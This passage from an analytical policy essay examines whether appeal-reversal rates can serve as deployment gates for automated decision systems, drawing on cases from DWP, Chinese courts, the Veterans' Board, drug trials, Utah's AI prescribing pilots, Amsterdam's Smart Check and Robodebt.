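But the measure was a poor indicator of initial quality even if DWP used it exactly as Newton described. Managers responsible for the first decisions would have looked better if reviewers had become less willing to change decisions, and the figure couldn't distinguish this from a real improvement. It also left out appeals. DWP told another enquirer that it received about 340 appeals in the same year for every 1,000 reconsiderations it decided. Reviewers changed 125 decisions per 1,000 reconsiderations, so if more than 37% of the appeals succeeded, tribunals corrected more decisions than reviewers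 did.

Published success rates suggest this is possible. The Independent reported that, for the disability benefit PIP, 65% of appeals that reached a tribunal succeeded, compared with 18% of reconsiderations. However, many appeals never reach a hearing, and DWP told the newspaper that the 80% measure did not apply to PIP at the time. The House of Commons committee that pressed DWP on the issue nevertheless described the measure as covering PIP.

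Newton announced in December 2017 that DWP would assure quality in other ways, because the figure had caused "anxiety and confusion". Dropping the figure had no obvious effect on PIP. The big rise in successful reconsiderations came only in 2019, when reviewers started contacting claimants for more evidence.

### Chinese judges who asked before ruling

Chinese courts went further than DWP by attaching personal penalties to reversals. Carl Minzner's *Judicial Disciplinary Systems for Incorrectly Decided Cases* (2009) describes local courts that disciplined judges when a higher court reversed them, sometimes only because the two courts interpreted the law differently. A judge could be fined or get a bad mark in her career file. Jonathan Kinkel and William Hurst's *The Judicial Cadre Evaluation System in China* (2015) examines the wider system of numerical evaluation, which made it easier for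 superiors to see and compare the work of judges and courts.

Judges could protect themselves by asking the higher court how to decide a difficult case before ruling on it, a practice called *qingshi*. The higher court was unlikely to reverse a judge who had followed its advice. But the losing party then had to appeal to the same court that had given the advice. The reversal rate looked good even though the appeal no longer provided an independent second opinion.

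The reversal rate fell because the two courts no longer decided independently. None of the six methods in the table quite covers this. The judge didn't discourage the appeal, and the higher court didn't become stricter.

An operator could do the same thing with software, perhaps without noticing. Suppose the city used its caseworkers' past rulings to train its system to predict which stops they would reverse, and to avoid those stops. If the caseworkers were right, the software would improve. If they habitually trusted employers' income figures, the software could still stop payments on the basis of false figures, because the caseworkers would uphold those stops. Reversals would fall in both cases. To tell which had happened, the city would need reviewers whose rulings it had not used in training.

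China's Supreme People's Court later weakened the incentives. In December 2014 it stopped ranking provincial high courts on its quality indicators and kept only a few binding ones, such as meeting legal deadlines. In 2015 it limited judges' personal liability mainly to deliberate violations and to gross negligence with serious consequences. Judges were no longer supposed to be punished for reversals that resulted from new evidence or reasonable differences in legal interpretation. The reforms didn't stop judges from asking higher courts for guidance before ruling. Numerical evaluation also continued, and the court introduced a new national set of quality indicators in 2023.

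### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

An operator might try to avoid these problems by judging itself on a random audit instead of its reversals. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals did this for years, and its audit became unreliable too.

The Board decides disputes over disability payments and other benefits for veterans. Those who lose can appeal to a federal court, which often sends the case back for a new decision (a remand). Attorneys checked a random sample of the Board's draft decisions, and when they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so that she could correct it before the decision went out.

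The attorneys checked drafts chosen at random, so *Quality review of mass adjudication* could treat the programme as an experiment. The checked and unchecked cases should have been otherwise alike, so if the checks prevented errors that mattered to the court, fewer of the checked cases should have been remanded. But the estimates, which were precise, showed no appreciable effect on remands or on how often veterans appealed.

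The study's explanation is that the programme was probably ineffective by design. The Board used the same checks to calculate the accuracy rate it reported to Congress, so every error the attorneys recorded made the Board look worse. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), the Board counted errors extremely deferentially and reported an accuracy rate of 91–95%. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three quarters of them.

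That last figure covers only the decisions that veterans appealed, and the court can send a decision back because the Board explained it badly. The experiment is more convincing because these complications affected checked and unchecked cases equally.

The accuracy rate helps explain the result. If it was 91–95%, the attorneys found fault with only five to nine drafts in 100. Even if the judges had corrected all of those, the other 91 to 95 would have gone out unchanged, so the programme could not have prevented most remands.

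In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the Board used the programme to satisfy Congress with "the appearance of accuracy". David Ames had run the Board's quality review office, so he knew the programme first-hand, but he had also come to distrust the institution he was evaluating.

The problem continued after the study. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), which presents an investigation by the congressional auditor GAO, reports that in fiscal year 2022 the Board's attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts of one type of decision. The resulting accuracy rate of 91.9% was just under the Board's 92% goal. The attorneys counted only errors that the Board considered "undebatable". Meanwhile, the court sent back all or part of more than 80% of the cases that veterans appealed to it.

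GAO also found that one official calculated the accuracy rate and nobody checked the result. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined. Judges were free to ignore the memo, and the Board didn't monitor whether they corrected the errors that the attorneys found.

The Board had some reasonable objections to being judged by remands. About three quarters of the reasons for remand concerned inadequate explanations, which officials considered a subjective standard. Many remands also come from an agreement between the veteran's representative and the department's lawyers, without a judge examining the case. But court officials told GAO that the parties to these agreements generally acknowledge that the department made a mistake or needs more information.

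Later updates to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) report that in December 2024 the Board adopted written rules for the calculation, which require a second official to certify the figures. The Board now calls the result a "quality assurance rate" instead of an "accuracy rate", a more modest and probably more honest name. It also asks judges whether they will correct each error and reports the share who agree. These changes help keep the arithmetic correct and should get more errors corrected. They don't address the attorneys' lenient definition of an error, which did much more than arithmetic mistakes to make the old rate misleading.

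### When "accuracy" means winning appeals

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report accuracy figures, which allow an even more direct link between appeals and reported quality. A 2024 regulation added a standard template that also includes precision (the share of removed posts that broke the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removed).

Neither the law nor the template specifies what data a platform must use to calculate accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues find that the text permits at least three approaches. A platform could have people re-examine a random sample of its decisions, which costs money every time. It could describe accuracy in words. Or it could count every decision that nobody successfully appealed as accurate, which costs almost nothing because the platform already has the records.

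Suppose a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. Under the third approach, its measured accuracy is 95.3%. If it became stricter about appeals and reversed only 20,000, its measured accuracy would rise to 98%, although the software would have made the same decisions. If all 47,000 reversals had been justified, the higher score would mean that 27,000 more lawful and permitted posts stayed offline. A longer appeal form would have a similar effect by discouraging appeals.

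The template provides some protection because platforms must explain how they calculated each indicator, so a careful reader should be able to tell whether 98% comes from a sample or from appeals. Agarwal and colleagues don't accuse any platform of choosing the easy definition, but they cite research that found platforms' reports using an "automation overturn rate" as a measure of accuracy.

They propose that platforms declare a target in advance, set it independently of the appeals record and publish it beside the result. A platform could set a target too low to miss, so they suggest requiring it to publish the target it uses internally. It could also keep a demanding target but redefine which posts the target covers, so it would have to fix that group when it declares the target. An outsider would still find it hard to check whether the published target was the one managers used.

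### Appeal measures in Medicare's star ratings

For years, CMS has based bonus payments to Medicare Advantage insurers partly on appeal results. The payments depend on a plan's star rating, which also helps patients compare plans. Two of the measures in the rating concern appeals: "Plan Makes Timely Decisions about Appeals", which measures speed, and "Reviewing Appeals Decisions", which is the share of cases in which an independent reviewer agreed with the insurer.

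Both still count, but the 2029 ratings, which cover performance in 2027, will be the first without them, according to Reed Smith's *CMS makes structural changes to Star Ratings system for Medicare Advantage*. How insurers handle appeals in 2026 will therefore still affect their 2028 ratings.

CMS is dropping 11 measures, many of them administrative. One reason, according to CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026), is that plans' scores have become high and vary little. Another reason, according to PQA's *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2027 and Certain Contract Year 2026 Policy* (2026), a detailed summary of the rule, is that many of the administrative measures have small denominators, so a few cases can change a plan's rating.

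These reasons apply to the group of measures as a whole, and they do not include gaming. But an expert panel that CMS consulted suggested considering the "gameability" of measures, as well as their reliability and small denominators.

Gaming could still have contributed to the high scores. An insurer can keep a weak denial out of the "Reviewing Appeals Decisions" measure by reversing it before the case reaches the independent reviewer. If it reverses every denial it expects the reviewer to overturn, it will get an excellent score no matter how many bad denials it issues. This would help patients who appeal but not those who accept the same kind of denial. CMS reports that plans have improved on these administrative measures since the ratings began. The improvement could come from better decisions, earlier reversals or both, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

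Some commenters worried that CMS would lose oversight of the plans. CMS responded that it would keep publishing the removed measures and use them to monitor compliance. That may be a better use of an appeals figure, because insurers will have less reason to manipulate it once it no longer affects their bonuses, and CMS can still investigate a plan whose results are unusually bad.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

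Gaming damages some uses of a measure more than others. This matters because a defender of the reversal rate could argue that operators can game any measure, as the Veterans' Board did with a random audit. Almost everyone who can influence an operator's reversal rate wants it to be low. If it exceeds the limit anyway, and the reversals are genuine, the true problem is probably worse than the rate indicates. But a low rate could come from either a good system or a manipulated one. Pressure to keep the rate low therefore makes a stop rule less sensitive, but it can make a go rule approve a system because its operator is good at avoiding reversals.

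Outside reviewers clearly find problems that insiders miss or excuse. The veterans' court sent back most of the appealed decisions that the Board's own attorneys had approved, and UK tribunals regularly overturn decisions that DWP's reviewers have upheld. There is much less evidence that outside review makes an organisation more accurate. Board officials told GAO that reducing remands was not their goal, so the court's rulings put limited pressure on them. The Chinese courts show that formally separate reviewers can lose their independence if they advise on cases they may later hear on appeal. The city could therefore let an outside reviewer explain the rules in general but not advise on individual stops.

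The main argument for fixed definitions is what happens without them. In Medicare's recovery audit pilot, the reversal share nearly doubled between two reports, at least partly because CMS had changed how it counted. An operator that can choose the counting rules after seeing the results can often choose whether it passes. Fixing definitions in advance prevents this, but a fixed definition can still be bad. The Veterans' Board, for example, wrote its own standards for what counted as an error. Someone other than the operator therefore has to check the definitions.

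Audits of uncontested decisions have the best record of finding mistakes. Medicare's inspector general, the auditors of US unemployment claims and Michigan's belated review of its fraud findings all found many errors that no appeal had corrected. But the only randomised evidence here, from the Veterans' Board, shows that checking a random sample doesn't necessarily reduce errors. The unemployment auditors interview people again and collect new evidence, whereas the Board's attorneys looked for undebatable errors in a draft. The Board's managers also had a reason to want few errors found. An audit is more likely to work if its standard is demanding and the auditors' employer doesn't benefit when they find few errors.

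The city could also test the auditors. Agarwal and colleagues recommend testing their own checks on data with known errors, and the same idea works for people. Suppose someone outside the audit team secretly adds 20 files with known wrong stops to the pile, and the auditors identify only eight of them as wrong. If the audit then finds errors in 3% of the real files, the true rate is probably closer to 7.5%. The planted mistakes would have to resemble real ones, which is difficult, especially for kinds that nobody has discovered yet. The test would at least show whether auditors had become lenient, and the city could give the same files to the caseworkers who decide contests. No trial has yet shown that this keeps an operator honest.

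Ames and colleagues recommend combining outside intervention, oversight by the people affected and better internal management, partly on the basis of a pilot that Ames designed at the Board. That seems sensible because each covers weaknesses in the others. Outsiders can challenge a lenient standard, claimants and their advocates can report letters that never arrive, and managers can fix the software.

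None of this would help if the operator chose an easy place for its pilot, because the decisions there really would be accurate. The city can prevent that by having someone other than the operator draw the pilot's 2,000 recipients at random from everyone the system will eventually cover.

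## What drug trial phases offer as a model

A good pilot result could mislead the city even if it draws its 2,000 recipients at random, leaves its letters and caseworkers unchanged, and publishes whatever it finds, because systems often do worse in wide use than in a small early test. Drug companies have dealt with this problem for decades by trying a new drug on a few people first and giving it to more only as the evidence improves.

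### Four phases and their failure rates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the group sizes below as typical. The success rates come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, which the trade group BIO published in 2021.

| Stage | Main question | People enrolled | Evidence needed to go on | Share that goes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | What doses can people tolerate? | 20–100 | A dose without unacceptable side effects | 52% |
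| Phase 2 | Does the drug seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Signs of benefit that justify a large trial | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | 300–3,000 | Usually a randomised comparison with a placebo or existing treatment | 58% |
| FDA review | Do all the results together justify approval? | None | Convincing evidence of safety and benefit | 91% |
| Phase 4 | What harms appear in wider use? | Thousands | Not applicable | Not applicable |

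At these rates, only about 8% of drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. Many fail in phase 2 because phase 1 mostly tests whether people tolerate a drug, not whether it works. The phase 3 failures are more worrying for the operator of a pilot, because every drug at that stage had shown some promise in patients, yet 42% got no further. Companies abandon some of these drugs for commercial reasons, but they also choose which drugs to advance to phase 3 by their phase 2 results, and some of the best results were lucky.

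The city could fool itself the same way. Suppose it tries five versions of its software, each on enough people to produce 200 stopped payments, and every version has a true reversal rate of 5%. There is a 48% chance that at least one version will meet the 3% limit by having six or fewer reversals. If the city expands that version, the observed reversal rate will probably rise to about 5%.

Drug failure rates are a good reason not to treat one encouraging pilot as final, though they don't predict how many decision systems would fail.

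### Monitoring boards and stopping boundaries

Some features of drug trials would transfer easily. The city could increase exposure in steps, first letting the software recommend stops that a caseworker must approve, then letting it act alone in one district. The city could also publicly register its main outcome and error budget before the pilot starts, as drug trial sponsors do.

Large trials often have a monitoring board of doctors and statisticians who don't work for the sponsor. The board can compare the treatment groups while the trial is running, which the researchers treating the patients normally can't. It recommends stopping the trial if the results cross a boundary that the trial's designers set in advance.

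The O'Brien–Fleming boundary, a common design, makes it very hard to stop a trial early, so a lucky start is very unlikely to end it. With five evenly spaced looks at the data and a 5% overall risk of a false positive, stopping at the first look requires a p-value of about 0.000005. The threshold rises to about 0.008 at the third look and about 0.04 at the last.

Boards often accept weaker evidence for stopping a trial for harm than for benefit, since they can't justify harming more patients just to be certain. A city could likewise demand strong evidence before it expands a pilot and much less before it pauses one. It would need a board that sees audited errors as well as reversals, and that can make its advice public if the city ignores it.

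### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug company tests the same molecule in phase 2 and phase 3. The city's engineers would fix faults between stages, as they should, but the earlier results would then apply to an old version of the software. The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices get specified changes approved in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. A city could make a similar list, but if its gate relied on reversals, the list would also have to cover changes to the letters.

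People also adapt to a decision system in ways that a body doesn't adapt to a pill. Caseworkers may check less carefully after months of seeing correct results from the software. Doctors in Medicare's AI prior authorization pilot seem to have requested fewer treatments. A short pilot may end before such changes have much effect.

Phase 3 trials usually have a control group, but pilots of decision systems rarely do. The housing software was wrong in 15% of its stops, but it would still be an improvement if caseworkers working alone would have been wrong in 20%. The city can't learn the caseworkers' error rate by looking only at people whose cases the software decided.

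Trial participants also agree to take part and can leave, whereas someone who needs housing benefit can't easily refuse to have software check her file. A pilot can also harm people outside it, such as a sister who lends a claimant money for rent. Some medical treatments do this too. Overuse of antibiotics, for example, makes them less effective for everyone. But most drug trials can reasonably concentrate on the people taking the drug.

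### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Trials often use a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. Researchers might measure blood pressure instead of waiting years to count strokes. A reversal rate used as a deployment gate is likewise a surrogate for the harm that wrong decisions cause.

A surrogate measure can improve while patients die. Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who have them frequently are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, hoping to prevent these deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs prevented them.

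The researchers first gave each patient a drug, and only those whose extra heartbeats it reduced could enter the main comparison. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to encainide or flecainide, or to a matching placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

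The researchers had expected the drugs to help or make no difference, so they planned a one-sided test for benefit. In April 1989, the monitoring board recommended stopping this part of the trial.

The drugs suppressed the extra beats as intended, but they apparently also caused other, fatal rhythm disturbances. Measuring the extra beats more precisely would not have revealed that danger.

The housing pilot with the longer appeal form had the same pattern. The software still made 30 mistakes, but the form cut reversals from 10 to 6. Uncorrected mistakes therefore rose from 20 to 24, even though the lower reversal count looked like an improvement.

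### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice described in 1989 when a surrogate can replace the true outcome. Let *Z* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome. His criteria are usually stated as four conditions:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate is associated with the true outcome.
4. Once we know the surrogate, the treatment tells us nothing more about the true outcome: P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

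Doctors trusted extra heartbeats as a warning sign because they were associated with death. But among patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, those who kept taking it died more often than those who did not, so the last condition was not met.

For a decision system, *Z* could be the version in use, including its letters and appeal form. *S* is whether a decision ends in a reversal, and *T* is whether the decision was wrong. Systems A and B from the earlier example fail the last condition badly, because among decisions that nobody reversed, 4.6% were wrong in System A and 0.6% in System B. Switching from one system to the other would also barely change the surrogate, *S*.

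Prentice's last condition is so strict that few medical surrogates are likely to meet it exactly. A reversal rate could still be useful if changes in it reliably predicted changes in the error rate.

### What would validate a reversal rate

Medical researchers often test a surrogate by comparing many trials. If treatments that improve the surrogate more also tend to improve survival more, the surrogate may be good enough to predict the result of the next similar trial.

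The city could do the same with versions of its system. In each comparison, it would randomly assign recipients to one of two versions, record the reversals, and audit a random sample of stops from both. After perhaps ten comparisons, it could check whether the version with fewer reversals usually made fewer mistakes, and by how much. Some versions should differ in their letters or forms, because these changes are most likely to break the relationship between reversals and mistakes. Auditors should also record the harm each mistake caused, because evictions could rise even if the number of mistakes fell.

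This validation would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 15% to 10%, auditors would need to check about 680 stops for each of the two versions being compared. Ten comparisons would require about 13,600 audits, and therefore about 136,000 recipients at the pilot's rate of one stop per ten recipients. A single city would do better to spend that money on auditing the system it wants to expand. A national agency that releases new versions for years might find validation worthwhile, but it would have to keep auditing some decisions because managers might begin to game the rate.

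### Side-effect reports as a closer comparison

Reversals resemble the reports of suspected side effects that doctors and patients send to regulators after a drug is approved. Both depend on someone noticing a problem, connecting it to a cause and taking the trouble to report it. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir's review of 37 studies, found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

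Multiplying the number of reports by 17 wouldn't reliably correct for this, because the right multiplier depends on the reporting rate. It would be 10 if 90% of side effects went unreported and 50 if 98% did. The reporting rate also varies between drugs, and news coverage can raise it suddenly without the drug becoming more dangerous. Regulators often don't know exactly how many people took the drug, either.

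Reports are most useful for rare, distinctive harms. If several people taking a new drug develop a liver disease that almost nobody gets otherwise, a regulator should investigate quickly. Reports are much worse at revealing an increase in a common condition. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) raised the risk of heart attacks, but many of its users were old enough to have heart attacks anyway, so doctors had little reason to blame the drug for any particular case. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a randomised trial found 46 patients with serious cardiovascular events on the drug and 26 on placebo, in groups of almost equal size.

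Contests probably have the same weakness. If software sent a tenant someone else's tax bill, she would notice and complain. If it made ordinary income errors slightly more often than caseworkers did, each error would look like a routine bureaucratic mistake, and only a comparison with a control group would reveal the increase.

Reversals are better evidence than side-effect reports in two ways. The operator knows how many decisions it made, and a reviewer has examined each contested case. But the operator still can't work out from reversals alone how common mistakes are.

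### Utah's prescribing pilots

In Utah, four companies have agreements to let AI renew or issue prescriptions under conditions that resemble trial phases. Physicians check every early prescription, whether or not a patient objects. This matters because a patient whose blood pressure drug is no longer right for her may feel fine and see no reason to complain.

Utah can relax a rule for one company for up to 12 months and then extend the agreement. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic, which renews existing prescriptions for common conditions, to report how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum. The office did set minimums for Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs.

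Nolla Health has issued new prescriptions for acne creams and gels since October 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages of Nolla's pilot, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the required agreement rate. Nolla must also miss no "hard stops", which are rules that block a prescription or pass the patient to a human, for example if the patient is pregnant. The fourth company, August AI, plans to renew prescriptions, but ASCO AI in Oncology reported in early October that August's pilot had not begun.

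| Company | Physician approves before issue | Physician reviews every case afterwards | Later checks | Agreement required to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients (later changed to 250 prescriptions per drug group) | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month | No number in the agreement |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
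| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Second stage, covering 500 patients | Weekly sample | At least 95% |

The published accounts of Nolla's pilot differ slightly on how often reviews take place. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly ones in the third, while the state describes weekly reviews followed by monthly checks of at least 10% of prescriptions. The state also requires two physicians to approve each early prescription.

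The thresholds for Legion and Nolla are deployment gates, though they are based on physician agreement instead of reversals. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a company that misses a benchmark can't advance. A severe adverse event also pauses automatic prescribing and returns the system to full physician review.

Legion's numbers show why several stages are useful. To exceed 98% agreement with physicians on 250 requests, the AI can have at most four disagreements. If physicians would disagree with it 2% of the time in the long run, it has about a 44% chance of passing. It would then have only about a 0.5% chance of passing the next stage, which allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests.

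### Doctronic's first five months

Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, and a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians thought the renewal was appropriate.

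The 97% figure is too favorable to the AI because second physicians reviewed only the cases that counted against it. Statisticians call this discrepant analysis, and it can make a medical test look more accurate than it is. If second physicians had also reviewed the renewals that the first had approved, and had questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have agreed with the AI in only about 83% of cases.

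The choice of figure could decide whether a system advances. Nolla's 95% threshold doesn't apply to Doctronic, but Doctronic would pass it with the 97% figure and fail it with the 91% figure. Both figures are below Legion's 98% threshold.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This comparison is better because it includes a human benchmark. However, the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI did not ask about dizziness, two physicians could agree with it and both be wrong. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent evaluation.

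According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident by about three months after the launch, and Doctronic rated the risk from each disagreement as minor to moderate at most. But a physician had approved every renewal, so this is evidence about the AI and the physician together. By the rule of three, even 250 renewals without serious harm would be consistent with a serious-harm rate of up to about one in 80.

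Physician agreement is also a surrogate. The state acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April, warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A physician who only checks whether each renewal is supported by the patient's file could miss this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that physicians review every renewal in phase one. That review addresses the risk from an unsupervised AI better than it addresses the lack of regular assessments.

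The state has since removed two ingredients from Doctronic's drug list. One is flecainide, which raised deaths in CAST, though doctors still prescribe it for some rhythm disorders. The state didn't explain the removals in its FAQ.

Contests have a small role in the Doctronic pilot. From phase two, the company must track how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician to review a case. These rates could reveal a problem that the reviewing physicians missed, especially because pharmacists see the prescriptions and can judge them professionally. Utah also tells companies to treat such requests as a sign that the system is working, so they have less reason to discourage requests than if they were told to keep the numbers low.

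Nolla does not appear to have published any results from its pilot. Before the launch, it reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, just above the state's threshold. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows state-approved auditors to examine de-identified patient data, so outsiders may be able to check the company's future figures.

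### Proposals for phased AI trials, and objections

*Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment of artificial intelligence applications* (You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues, 2025) proposes four phases for AI in healthcare. Hospitals would first test whether a system is safe, then whether it works under favourable conditions, then whether it improves on existing care, and would keep monitoring it afterwards. Of these steps, Utah's pilots most obviously lack the comparison with existing care.

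Utah is considering a "Clinical Trial Framework" as one of several long-term ways to regulate medical AI. Another option, closer to how physicians qualify, would have the FDA evaluate a system before it enters a "digital residency" under state supervision. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, also argues for licensing, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. For a system that does many different tasks, a licence is a better fit than a separate trial for each one. But a company can replace its model overnight, whereas a physician changes little in the year after qualifying.

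The most serious objection to phased trials is that an AI system can change after it has been tested. Doctronic's physicians judged 31% of the AI's referrals overly cautious, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That version would need new evidence, because the additional renewals would be ones the old version had referred as too risky. State officials said they were in no hurry to make the system less cautious. In commentary summarised by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that companies may make significant changes after adoption with less scrutiny than they faced at the start.

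Repeating every phase for every update would be too slow. A reasonable compromise would be to run each new version on stored cases first, compare its decisions with the old version's, and have physicians approve the first few hundred prescriptions on which the two differ. This would concentrate the review on the new behaviour, though it would miss mistakes that both versions make.

Others object that a pilot is too small, or that the state lacks the authority to approve one. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, argued in Fortune (2026) that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale. The same concern applies to any staged trial, which is why drug regulators continue to look for side effects after approval. The legal scholar Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may be a medical device that needs FDA review, which a state can't waive. Utah maintains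 that its agreements affect only state rules and don't interfere with the FDA's authority.

Utah has asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 more pilot proposals. If physicians would disagree with each of 40 systems 3% of the time, about five would pass a first stage like Legion's by luck. Almost none would pass the second stage, so the state shouldn't let companies skip it because they did well in the first.

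## Staged rollouts by governments and AI companies

Utah told two companies how often physicians had to agree with their AI before it could move to the next stage. Most governments and AI companies that release a system in stages publish no such threshold. We can still ask what they measured at the small stage, who could have stopped the expansion, and whether contests or reversals influenced the decision.

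### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can send it to investigators if something looks wrong. The investigators can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. The city built a model called Smart Check to choose which applications to investigate, hoping to carry out fewer investigations and find a real problem in more of them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describe what happened, using data the city disclosed.

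The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged. The caseworkers' choices were biased against Dutch citizens and against women. The engineers then changed how much weight the model gave to different cases in its training data. After that, it appeared to treat Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally and to be more accurate than the caseworkers.

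In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than other applicants. It increased the number of investigations, and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking out applications with problems. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold for flagging too low, which would have been easy to fix, but finds the new bias harder to explain.

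The sources disagree about whether the pilot had a control group. According to Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model replaced the old process, so the city could not compare the two. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* may explain the difference. It describes an employee who checked whether each flagged application deserved an investigation. That employee already knew the model's answer, so the check was not an independent comparison. The register also dates the pilot to April–July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June–August.

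Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, though some of the team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The evidence of bias against women was not overwhelming. If about 15% of applicants were wrongly flagged and half of the 1,600 were women, a gap of 22% or more between the sexes would arise by chance about one time in ten. But the city was in effect using a go rule, which required evidence that the model wasn't discriminating. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" show this.

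### Harm without a decision to contest

None of these accounts mentions contests or reversals in the Smart Check pilot, and counting them would have been little use, because a wrongly flagged applicant faced an investigation rather than a refusal. Applicants who were cleared received their benefits and had nothing to appeal, even if the payment came late and investigators had examined their bank statements. A city adviser's figures suggest that more than half of investigations of applications find no wrongdoing.

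Even if people could have contested a flag, the result would have depended on the denominator. These are the figures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |

If everyone who was wrongly flagged had objected and won, the reversal rate per flag would have been higher for Dutch applicants, so an official might have concluded that the model was harder on them. The city instead divided each group's wrong flags by all applicants in that group, and by that measure the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants. Both calculations are correct, but only the second measures what the city was worried about, which was an uneven burden of unjustified investigations.

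The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded Amsterdam to drop age and some other variables. In March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the experiment altogether, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It had no power to stop the pilot. The elected city council learned of the plan only in the month the pilot was due to begin. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm publicly and win democratic approval before adopting it. Amsterdam consulted far more people than most governments do, but it did not meet that requirement.

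Stopping the pilot also sent applications back to caseworkers whose choices the city had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objects that returning to the caseworkers was also a decision. His objection is reasonable, although the model had not performed better than the caseworkers and would have caused more investigations.

### Robodebt's reassuring pilot

Australia's Robodebt scheme had data on contested debts from the start. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their tax records, and demanded money back if the two didn't match. When someone did not supply details for each fortnight, the system spread their earnings evenly over the period of employment. If a tax record showed a student employed for the full tax year, July to June, on $13,000, she would seem to have earned $500 every fortnight,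 even if she had done all the work by December and claimed benefits only afterwards. Michigan's fraud software made much the same mistake with quarterly wages.

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017), describes a pilot that the department ran in 2015 with 2,600 people. About 70% of cases ended in a debt, which implies roughly 1,800 debts. People lodged 45 appeals and withdrew nine. The department reported a 2% appeal rate, which it said was below normal.

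Reviewers had finished only eight of the appeals by then, and had changed the debt in seven. The reversal share was 88%, but the overall reversal rate was only 0.4%. If reviewers had changed the debt just as often in the remaining appeals, the overall rate would have reached about 1.7%, so Robodebt would have passed a 3% limit even if the gate had waited for every appeal. The high reversal share was a better warning, though it was based on only eight cases and the department attributed most of the changes to slight miscalculations.

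People's silence was weak evidence that their debts were correct. About 60% did not contact the department after the first letter, and half of those who made contact went ahead with the tax office's figures. So roughly four in five people never gave the department their own account of what they had earned and when.

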